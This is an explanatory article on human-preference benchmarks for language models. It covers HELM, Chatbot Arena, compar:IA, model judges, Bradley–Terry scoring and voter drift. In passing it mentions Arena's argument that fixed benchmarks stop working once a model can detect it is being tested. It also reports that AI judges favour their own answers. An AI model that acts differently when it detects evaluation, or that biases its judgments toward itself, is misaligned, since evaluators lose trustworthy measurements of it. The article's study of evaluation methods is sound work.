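# Human preference benchmarks for AI models: HELM, Chatbot Arena, and what crowd and expert comparisons can show

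## What HELM and Chatbot Arena measure

Human preference benchmarks rank AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The best known is Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous language models (the programs behind products such as ChatGPT) and vote for the better reply. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their collaborators launched it in April 2023. It took the name LMArena in September 2024, when it moved to its own web domain. It became a company in April 2025 and has been called Arena since January 2026.

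Arena takes its votes from whoever visits the site. Other benchmarks use model judges or experts instead. A model judge is a language model that scores answers or chooses between them. In an expert comparison, people with verified professional or doctoral knowledge of the task choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. Both experts and model judges may grade answers with a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Researchers usually compare two judges by reporting their agreement, which is how often they give the same verdict on the same comparison.

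HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a standardised test suite from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). It often appears next to Arena in lists of AI benchmarks, but software does most of the scoring, so it is mostly not a human preference benchmark. It is a useful contrast here because it shows how much one can learn about a model without asking people what they think of its answers.

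### HELM as first published

In 2022 it was hard to compare language models because developers tested them on different things. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the published results for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) and found that the average model had scores on only 17.9% of the tests they considered central. Two major models, T5 and one of Anthropic's early systems, had not been tested on any of the same datasets. Developers who used the same dataset often prompted their models differently, and for one model on one test, changing the prompt could move accuracy from 30% to 80%.

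HELM's basic unit is the scenario, a combination of a task, a subject area and a language, such as summarising news articles in English. The first version had 16 core scenarios, all in English, and 26 further ones aimed at particular skills and risks. For each core scenario the team tried to measure seven things:

- accuracy;
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right;
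- robustness, or how accuracy holds up when the input contains typos and similar disturbances;
- fairness, which includes how accuracy holds up when the dialect changes;
- bias;
- toxicity;
- efficiency.

HELM covers 98 of the 112 possible pairings of scenario and metric. Using several metrics on the same scenarios reveals weaknesses that accuracy alone doesn't show. For example, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-best accuracy on a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the text was altered to test robustness.

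HELM tested all 30 models under the same conditions. Each prompt contained up to five solved examples followed by the test question, in deliberately plain wording. The 4,939 runs took $38,001 in fees to commercial providers and about 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time. They raised the average share of core scenarios on which each model had been tested from 17.9% to 96.0%. The team published every prompt and output, so readers can check what a model wrote. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a model may do badly with HELM's generic prompts but well with prompts that suit it better.

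### Where HELM used people

Automatic scoring needs something to compare an answer with. This is simple for multiple-choice questions, and for short free-text answers HELM can count the words shared with a stored reference. The method fails for longer writing, so the 2022 study also used human raters to judge the summaries and disinformation that models produced on request.

A larger exercise, *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), followed in February 2024. It used ratings to grade answers to open-ended requests because comparing them with a stored reference answer can penalize good responses. In the paper's example, someone asks for a weekend activity and the reference answer is about sport. A suggestion to have dinner with friends would score close to zero, although nothing is wrong with it. Four models answered instructions from seven sets, and four evaluators graded the answers: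 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, others recruited through Scale AI, and two model judges, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Each evaluator rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness.

GPT-4 came out best overall, but Claude v1.3 had the highest averages for understandability and harmlessness, a difference that a single vote for "the better answer" would not show. The evaluators often disagreed. Across all criteria, correlations between pairs of evaluators ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, where 1 would mean that their marks rose and fell together perfectly. GPT-4's marks for individual answers correlated at 0.66 with those of the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.56 with those of the Scale workers, rising to 0.85 and 0.90 for averages over a whole set of instructions. Some rise was to be expected, because averaging smooths out individual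 disagreements. Zhang and colleagues are still right that a model judge of that generation could stand in reasonably well for crowdworkers over hundreds of answers, but much less well for any single answer.

HELM Instruct had raters score one answer at a time, a deliberate departure from Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. When the study appeared, GPT-4 had an Arena score of 1162. From that score, a reader could infer that users preferred GPT-4 to lower-scoring models, but not whether it made things up 1% or 50% of the time.

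### Later versions, and HELM's status in 2026

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) called the original HELM "quite heavyweight" and cut it down to a test of capabilities in *HELM Lite*. They dropped the altered inputs used to test robustness and fairness because both closely tracked accuracy, and they dropped calibration because outsiders could no longer get probabilities from many newer models. They added questions from medicine, law and translation. The Lite version therefore lacks most of what made HELM "holistic" in 2022, several metrics on every scenario. It still tests all models under identical conditions and takes marks off correct answers in the wrong format, so GPT-4 Turbo, which was worse at following instructions, ranked below the older GPT-4. This penalty is rather harsh unless another program will read the output.

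The same concern led to a separate leaderboard for MMLU, a widely quoted multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that developers had been using non-standard prompting to get the MMLU scores they reported, which made the scores hard to compare.

HELM Capabilities is the general-purpose successor. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm* lists its five scenarios:

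- GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions;
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU;
- IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check;
- WildBench, which uses requests from real users;
- Omni-MATH, a set of competition-level mathematics problems.

HELM's main leaderboard no longer relies only on fixed answer keys, because it includes WildBench, which uses AI models as judges. Stanford and its partners also used the HELM software for specialised leaderboards, such as MedHELM for medical tasks.

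HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's documentation page, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. For software, this usually means repairs rather than new development. HELM's results had already begun to age. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* leaderboard (December 2025) includes OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which ranked 106th on Arena's text leaderboard by November 2026. HELM Arabic also leaves out any model whose step-by-step "thinking" mode cannot be switched off. HELM remains useful more for its method and its archive of prompts and answers than for choosing a current model.

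### One battle on Arena

Arena calls each comparison a battle. A visitor types a question, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can ask follow-up questions, which go to both models, and then votes that Model A won, Model B won, the two tied, or both answers were bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this prevents people from judging a model by its reputation. A model can still reveal its identity by mentioning its name or its maker, so the operators filter out conversations that contain such words.

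Chatbot Arena's users write their own prompts and choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that it is difficult to get thousands of strangers to apply a grading rubric in the same way, and much easier to ask them which answer they prefer. The votes don't record the reasons for these preferences. A voter may have checked the facts, liked the tone, or read only the first paragraph. Most conversations are also short, with an average of 1.3 turns in the data up to January 2024.

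Chatbot Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others. Chiang and colleagues directed more votes to pairs of similar strength, because the result is nearly certain when a strong model faces a very weak one, and the vote adds little information. They later proposed a rule that favours the pairs where one more vote would most reduce uncertainty. To keep the uneven sampling from distorting the ranking, they weight each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing that pair, so votes on rarely shown pairs count for more.

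### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every AI model a single number for its strength, and it assumes that the difference between two strengths determines the odds of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(strength of A − strength of B)))

The logarithm of the odds that A beats B equals A's strength minus B's. This formula makes it possible to compare AI models that have never been compared directly. If A beats C at odds of 2 to 1, and C beats B at 2 to 1, the formula implies that A beats B at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. This is a strong assumption because it rules out a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, as could happen if one model were better at code and another at poetry.

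Leaderboards show these strengths on a more familiar scale, which comes from the Elo system for rating chess players. Multiplying each strength by about 174 and adding a constant gives the Arena score, and the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

The formula uses only the difference between two models' scores. Adding 500 points to every model on the leaderboard would not change any prediction, so a score of 1500 has no meaning by itself. Because the fit only compares the models with each other, a "both are bad" vote counts as a tie and cannot lower both scores together.

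Arena originally used Elo, which updates the ratings after every game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result is surprising. This makes the ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose two models start at 1000, with a maximum transfer of 32 points, a common setting in chess. A wins the first battle and rises to 1016, while B drops to 984. B then wins the second. Because that result was slightly unexpected, B takes about 17.5 points from A and finishes about 3 points ahead, even though each model has won once. Giving later results more influence makes sense for chess players, because their strength changes and recent games are better evidence of their current level, but a fixed version of a language model does not change between battles.

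The joint fit uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. It searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable, and in the example above it would put A and B exactly level. To do this, it minimizes the sum of a penalty for each vote, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the strengths give to the actual result. A win given a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the total, while one given 10% adds 2.30, so strengths that make many of the real votes improbable produce a high total. Chiang and colleagues switched to this method because it gives better statistical estimates.

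### Confidence intervals and ranks

A score based on a sample of votes is uncertain, and a confidence interval shows by how much. If Arena repeatedly collected new batches of votes from the same kind of people with the same kind of questions, and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would give. Chiang and colleagues calculate the intervals with a method that stays valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry assumption is not exactly true. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample of votes, so the scores could move well outside it if different people voted with different questions.

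More votes make the interval narrower, with diminishing returns. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* (2026), a copy of Arena's table from March 2026, shows an interval of plus or minus 3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro after 103,000 votes and plus or minus 9 for the newer GPT-5.4 after 4,965. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about twenty times as many votes, and its interval was one third as wide.

Chiang and colleagues' method also accounts for this uncertainty when it assigns ranks. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If the top two models score 1527 and 1520, each plus or minus 3, the first interval starts at 1524 and the second ends at 1523, so the models rank first and second. At plus or minus 9, the intervals overlap and both models rank first. The method guarantees with high probability that no model ranks worse than it should, but a model can rank better than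 it should. This is most likely for a new model with few votes and a wide interval.

### What the gaps mean in practice

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, with two versions of Google's Gemini 4 at the top. A formula converts the top model's lead over other models into an expected win rate, the share of battles in which users would prefer its answer.

| Opponent of Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) | Opponent's score | Gap | Expected win rate for Gemini 4 Carbon |
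|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2nd | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High), 10th | 1,501 | 26 | 54% |
| Muse Spark 1.2, 15th | 1,493 | 34 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

The top two models are 7 points apart, which means the leader would win only slightly more than half of its battles against the runner-up. Arena's overview page shows no intervals next to the scores, so a reader cannot tell from that page whether the gap is more than noise. The model in 15th place would still win about 45 of 100 battles against the leader. The higher-scoring model's expected win rate is about 52% with a 15-point gap, 64% with a 100-point gap and 91% with a 400-point gap.

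The comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash is perhaps the most useful one for a buyer. Arena describes it as offering solid performance at a hundredth of the price, and by the formula users would still prefer its answer to the leader's in 37 battles out of 100. Whether the leader is worth the extra money depends on what was wrong with the cheaper answers in the other 63. The score doesn't show this, because a slightly stiff tone and a dangerous error in a drug dose each count as one lost vote.

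### Two meanings of "win rate"

HELM and Chatbot Arena both report a win rate, but they calculate it differently. On Arena, it is the share of comparisons in which people preferred a model's answer. HELM's mean win rate is based on automatic scores, not votes. It is the share of other models that a given model outscores in each scenario, averaged over all scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) likens it to a Borda count, an election method in which a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked lower.

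A small invented example shows how this behaves. Three models take two tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 0.50 |
| B | 89 | 80 | 0.75 |
| C | 40 | 79 | 0.25 |

Model A outscores B and C on the first test and neither on the second, so its mean win rate is 0.50. B outscores C on the first test and both rivals on the second, so it leads with 0.75. Without C, A and B have each won one test, and both score 0.50, although neither model's answers have changed. In the HELM Lite results, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can interpret a mean win rate without knowing which other models were in the comparison. *InstructEval* (2023) raises a second objection, that the measure shows the order of the models but not the distances between them. In the example, A's one-point win on the first test counts as much as B's thirty-point win on the second.

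The Stanford team accepted these drawbacks because different scenarios use different metrics, and averaging a percentage of correct answers with a measure of word overlap produces a number that is hard to interpret. Later leaderboards still report a mean score. In Stanford CRFM's (2025) results for tasks with very long inputs, GPT-4.1 came first with a mean of 0.588, which does not depend on which other models are in the table. That mean combines five results, including 0.97 for multiple-choice questions about novels and 0.174 for the word overlap between the model's plot summaries and the reference summaries.

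## The case for letting users vote

Much of what people ask chatbots for has no single right answer. A wedding speech or advice on a difficult email can be good in many ways, which automatic metrics like HELM's handle badly. Chiang and colleagues designed Chatbot Arena for such requests. They argue that a definitive right answer is often hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish for complex tasks, so a benchmark for these tasks has to rely on what people prefer.

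They also object to fixed question sets. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the data that developers use to train new models. This is called contamination, and because of it a high score may only show that the model has seen the test before. Arena avoids a fixed set by having its users supply the questions.

The same users then judge the answers. Someone who asks for a short summary knows whether they meant two sentences or a page, while a hired rater has to guess. In June 2025 LMArena, as the company was then called, added that its voters are unpaid and so vote out of genuine interest, and that they include specialists whom labelling firms could not hire. This is a good argument for user votes when the best answer depends on taste or purpose, but it is weaker for factual questions, because people often ask about things they don't know, and voters do miss errors.

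The last argument is that anonymity keeps a famous brand from winning votes by its name alone. Visitors can also chat with models they choose by name, but LMArena does not count votes from those conversations towards the ranking.

### How many votes, and how new the questions are

Arena had about 240,000 votes in January 2024 and just over 3 million in April 2025. By June 2026 it had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. These totals cover the whole platform, which also compares images, videos and code, so the text leaderboard rests on fewer votes. In October 2026 Arena claimed tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). By then the company had also begun arguing that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model can detect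 that it is being tested.

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. It represented each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers and counted two prompts as duplicates if the similarity between their lists was at least 0.7, a threshold chosen by reading sample pairs. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts had no duplicate from any earlier day in the data. Fewer than 1% matched a question in a popular benchmark.

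Many of the duplicates were harmless. About 2.1% of all prompts were some version of "hi", and Arena removes the extra copies before calculating the ranking. Users often put the same question to several pairs of models on the same day. Other duplicates were well-known trick questions, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". These became more common in August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and people came to test it.

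New prompts make it hard for a model to memorise answers, but developers can still study what voters like. LMArena later put the share of new prompts at around 70% a month and concluded that no model could predict or plan for the questions. That conclusion is too strong, because a developer can train a model to write the sort of cover letter that voters like, even if a new request for one shares no wording with earlier requests. LMArena also gives developers some of its data to help them improve their models.

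The questions also need to be varied, and hard enough to separate good models from weaker ones. Chiang and colleagues used software to sort prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1% of the prompts. They took 30 prompts from each of several clusters and had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, a weaker open model. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. Votes on easy questions therefore add little information about which model is more capable. LMArena (2025) classed about a third of prompts as hard in data from April to July 2025.

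### The 2024 check against experts

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of users' votes by having experts judge some of the same battles. They randomly drew 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo (the published percentages suggest 160 for each pairing). The experts were Berkeley graduate students who did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle.

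The crowd agreed with individual experts on 72.8% to 83.1% of battles, and the two experts agreed with each other on 79.4% to 89.8%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer, and most of the crowd's additional disagreement to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. They concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

Much of this agreement could be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo was much the stronger model in both pairings, so two judges who mostly voted for it would often agree even if they noticed different things. Against Llama-2-13B, the crowd preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 81.2% of battles and the first expert in 89.4%. Ignoring ties, if their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 of battles, or about 75%. The table gives the same calculation for every pair of judges.

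| Judges | Llama-2-13B battles: agreement | Expected by chance | GPT-3.5 Turbo battles: agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

In one case the crowd and the expert agreed slightly less often than chance would predict, and in the other three they agreed more often, by 5 to 12 points. The study is therefore only modest evidence that a single vote matches an expert's view of the same battle.

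A leaderboard needs less agreement than this because it averages thousands of votes. The crowd and both experts preferred GPT-4 Turbo to each of its opponents, so they put the models in the same order, but they differed on the size of the gap. The crowd's 81.2% win rate for GPT-4 Turbo corresponds to a gap of about 254 points on Arena's scale, and the experts' 86.9% and 89.4% to gaps of about 329 and 370. Because the check used pairings with a clear favourite, it cannot show whether crowds and experts would agree on the order of models a few points apart, as the leaders were in November 2026.

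### Voters who became harder to please

A ranking built on votes would be unreliable if voters' preferences kept changing. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, published in November 2026, Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu tested whether they did, using Arena's public voting records from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between models that stayed the same, which were either dated versions that a company had promised not to change or open models with fixed published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

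They then compared each pair of models only with itself at different times. If voters judge the same two models differently in March and July, the cause must be the voters, their prompts or the way the platform runs the models, rather than the models' abilities.

The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Between January and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those that named a winner) stayed at about two thirds. The estimated trend in that share was 0.00 points a month, and the 95% interval allowed for a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over the whole period.

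Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations. The rise remained when they adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and when they looked only at easy English questions or only at periods between changes to the website. It also appeared when they followed the same voter over time, at 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Voters had most likely become used to better AI. The average model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often as before, in 20.6% of battles compared with 19.4%.

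Voters' standards can change, which favours comparisons over ratings. If a voter privately values two answers at 6 and 5 and will accept anything above 4, the first answer wins. If the voter's standard rises to 7, the vote becomes "both are bad", although the first answer is still better. Ratings from 1 to 5, like those in HELM Instruct, could drift in the same way, making an unchanged model seem to get worse. Ratings can still be useful if the evaluators keep some unchanged models in the test and measure the drift on those. When Chen and colleagues did this for 18 models, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

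Arena's scores are still somewhat affected, because the calculation treats "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose 70% of votes on a pair name a winner, and the stronger model gets two thirds of them. If a tie counts as half a win, that model scores 62%, or a lead of about 83 points. If only 56% of votes name a winner and the stronger model still gets two thirds of them, its lead shrinks to about 66 points. The models stay in the same order but look closer in strength.

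The evidence also has limits. The data end in August 2024, before the models on today's leaderboard existed. Most of the votes come from 2024, and in the smaller 2023 sample the stronger model's share did fall, by up to 9.4 points. The average can also stay flat while the share rises in some pairs and falls in others. Finally, "stronger" here means stronger according to Arena's own votes. Voters were consistent with one another over time, but they could have been consistent while sharing the same mistaken preferences.

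### compar:IA and other arenas

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's own arena, a free public service that the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital affairs directorate opened in October 2024. The service requires no account and works much like Arena, but after the vote it also shows an estimate of the energy the models used. By 7 February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, about 89% of them in French, and it offered 104 models.

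The French service's main purpose is to fill a gap in French-language data. Only 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public dataset from the team behind Chatbot Arena, were in French. The service publishes its prompts, votes and message-level reactions, after removing the roughly 5% of conversations that appear to contain personal information. Since November 2025 it has also published a Bradley–Terry ranking, which its team calls indicative.

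Termignon and colleagues acknowledge limits to what the ranking can show. They collect no information on age, occupation or education, so they cannot tell which groups prefer which models or correct for missing groups. They believe their users are unusually interested in AI, and their outreach through schools and universities adds to this. Because any prompt may be published, people are reluctant to enter confidential work, and law and health each account for only 3% to 4% of the topics. Visitors may also write short questions to test the models instead of bringing real tasks.

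Some of the problems are technical. For a time, the open models on compar:IA ran without the system prompts that commercial models usually have, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Users may also vote against an answer because it was slow. These problems are not unique to France, and public ownership does not solve them, but open data lets other researchers look for them.

The team suggests separate arenas for particular professions, with selected participants. Developers have already built public arenas for narrower tasks. In Copilot Arena, programmers compare code suggestions while they work, and in SciArena, people vote on answers to scientific questions. *DSArena* (2026) extends the method to data science, where users compare whole analytical reports and give reasons for their votes.

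### Who votes

Researchers know little about the people who vote on Arena. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be AI hobbyists and researchers, but had not surveyed them. Arena now describes its users as "builders, researchers, and creative professionals", without saying how many belong to each group. The data on language are better. English accounted for 77% of conversations up to January 2024 and slightly more than half by mid-2025, when LMArena counted over 100 languages.

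In the battles that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes. Many visitors may never vote, since by June 2026 Arena had roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

Arena tells its users that more votes make the leaderboard more "reliable and representative". More votes do narrow the confidence intervals, but they make the leaderboard more representative only if they come from people who were missing before. Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and everyone else prefers B 60% of the time. If programmers cast 70% of the votes, A wins 54% of battles. At a company where one person in ten is a programmer, A would win only 42%. Another million votes from the same mix of visitors would measure the 54% more precisely, but a company that relied on the leaderboard would still choose the model its staff prefer less often.

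Opinion pollsters deal with this by giving more weight to groups that are underrepresented in their sample, which requires knowing who answered. An arena that lets people vote without saying anything about themselves attracts more voters but doesn't collect the information needed for this correction.

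## The case for automated judging, and how closely it matches people

A preference benchmark that uses model judges doesn't have to wait for people to vote. For a single study, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) collected 866,250 verdicts from five model judges, more than three times the number of votes compar:IA gathered in sixteen months.

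A model judge also makes the test more controlled. On Arena, every battle has its own question, so some models may get harder questions by chance. With a model judge, all models can answer the same questions, and the same instructions apply to every answer. A judge kept on the same version also does not become stricter over time, whereas Arena's voters became harder to please between 2023 and 2024. A developer can change one thing about a model, rerun the test the same evening and see the effect. A bank that runs the judge on its own machines can also use confidential letters that nobody should paste into a public arena.

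These advantages make automated judging the only practical option for routine testing during development, but they matter much less if the judge gives high ratings to answers that people dislike.

### How a pairwise judge works

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the 750 questions in the second version of the Arena-Hard benchmark. Of these, 500 are difficult requests about subjects such as software and mathematics, and 250 are requests for creative writing. Each model answers every question once. The judge receives a prompt with the question, two answers and instructions for comparing them. It returns one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other, with a tie in the middle.

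Many automated judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) ran each comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and averaged the results. If a judge picks the first answer both times, it has chosen each model once, and the two choices cancel out. Swapping doubles the number of judge calls, and if the judge responds only to the order, the comparison still doesn't show which answer is better.

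The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, so 750 questions require 173,250 verdicts from each judge. Most benchmarks avoid this by comparing every model with one fixed reference model, also called an anchor, which cuts the total to about 16,500. Each model then gets a win rate against the reference:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of questions

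A model with 400 wins, 50 ties and 300 losses scores 425/750, or 56.7%. If another model scores 52%, the benchmark ranks it lower, although the judge never compared the two. Ranking them this way assumes that the model that does better against the reference would also win a direct comparison. Judges sometimes violate this assumption on individual questions, preferring A to the reference, the reference to B, and B to A. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept the assumption as good enough for averages over hundreds of questions.

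### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), from the team behind Chatbot Arena, was the first influential test of model judges. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human experts. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures cover only comparisons in which both judges picked a winner. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, they fall to 66% and 63%.

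GPT-4 therefore did as well as another human on both counts. But many of the comparisons were easy, because the six models in the test ranged widely in ability, from GPT-4 itself to a 13-billion-parameter model with no training in conversation. When the team gave GPT-4 two similar answers from the same model and then swapped their order, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with a reference model's. Its early versions rewarded long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues showed that one GPT-4 model scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose. They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the answers. They then used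 it to calculate the win rate the model would have had if both answers had been equally long. This narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6% and raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

Long answers are often better, so some preference for them is reasonable. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares twelve automated judges with human labels to measure how much more the judges favor length than people do. People preferred the longer response in about 60% of comparisons, and ten of the twelve judges preferred it more often. When people rated two responses as tied but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer one about 69% of the time.

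The Chatbot Arena team also created Arena-Hard. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used software to select 500 difficult prompts from the site's users, and reported a 98.6% correlation with the human ranking. Arena has still objected when outsiders used Arena-Hard results to draw conclusions about the voting platform, calling Arena-Hard "not representative of Chatbot Arena". Using a model as the judge also does not prevent contamination when the questions are public and fixed, a weakness that *Auto Arena of LLMs* (2024) identifies in both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

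### How rankings can match when verdicts do not

A correlation of 0.98 sounds as if the judge and the voters almost always agree. It means only that they put the models in nearly the same order, and they can do that while disagreeing about a large share of the answers. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions, with these results:

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
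| People prefer A | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| People prefer B | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge and the people agree on 36 + 16 = 52 of the 100 questions, hardly better than tossing a coin. Both still give A a win rate of 60%, because the 24 disagreements in one direction cancel the 24 in the other. If the same thing happened with every pair of models, the two rankings would be identical, with a correlation of 1.

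A judge that agrees with people more often than another judge does can still produce a worse ranking. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60 of 100 questions. A judge matches them on 85 of the 100 but chooses B on the other 15, perhaps because B writes longer answers. A's win rate drops from 60% to 45%, which puts B in first place. Whether the disagreements favour particular models matters more for a leaderboard than how many there are.

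*DSArena*, the arena for data analysis, had three model judges vote on 500 pairs of reports that users had already compared. Each judge agreed with the users on 66% to 67% of pairs, but the judges' rankings of the twelve models correlated with the users' ranking at only 0.46 to 0.64. Some of this difference is noise, since each model appeared in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons, but some of it is systematic. Users chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of comparisons and the judges did so in 56.7%, while the judges more often chose analyses in which the model had made more use of its software tools. Models that write well-illustrated reports therefore do better with users than with the judges, and collecting more verdicts from the same judges would not remove that difference.

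### The choice of reference model

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much the reference model matters by using each of 22 models in turn. They compared the resulting rankings with Arena's human ranking, using a measure called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ equals 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, τ ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 across the 22 reference models, averaging 0.48. At 0.48, the judge and Arena's voters put about 74% of model pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

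The worst reference was o3, the strongest model in the study. It beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 questions, so those questions could not show which of the others was better. With o3 as the reference, only 45% of the results separated one model from another, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the best reference by this measure. Nearly every model beats a very weak reference, which also makes it hard to tell them apart, so the researchers recommend using a model from the middle of the field.

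Even with a good reference model, Arena-Hard's 750 questions are too few to reliably separate closely matched models. If one model does better than another on 55% of the questions that separate them, a standard statistical test needs 617 such questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting that many takes about 1,012 questions in total with the most informative reference and 1,372 with o3. For three models or fewer, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing every pair directly, because this takes no more verdicts than comparing each model with an outside reference.

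The reference is not the main reason the judge's ranking differs from Arena's. When DeepSeek-V3 compared all pairs directly, τ was 0.495, barely above the average with a reference. For the other four judges, τ ranged from 0.33 to 0.51 on the same test.

These results are much lower than the 0.98 of 2024, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 0.98 is a Spearman correlation, which is usually higher than Kendall's τ for the same two rankings. Models of similar strength are also harder to rank than a mixture of strong and weak ones. The judge's ranking covers hard technical questions and creative writing, while Arena's score covers everything its users ask, so part of the gap may reflect what the models do well rather than a difference in taste between judge and voters. The 2026 result is still a good reason not to use the old correlations as evidence for a new judge, set of models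 or set of questions.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Developers often choose a leading model as the judge and also want to know where it ranks, so a model can end up judging its own work. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, September 2026) reports as its main result that judges "prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do".

The 70% figure probably means a relative increase over the rate at which people choose a model's answers. If people choose a model's answer in 30 of 100 comparisons, the same model acting as judge would choose it in 51. The increase cannot be the same for every model, since one that people already choose in 60% of comparisons would have to choose its own answers in 102% of them. Arena's summary does not give the human rate, so nobody can convert the figure into places or points on a leaderboard.

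*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar effect on medical questions. Eight models judged a set of answers that included their own. Every judge, including those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by an average of 1.22 places.

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, where nobody can establish which answer is better. They found that stronger models prefer their own answers more, but that much of this preference is justified because those answers are better.

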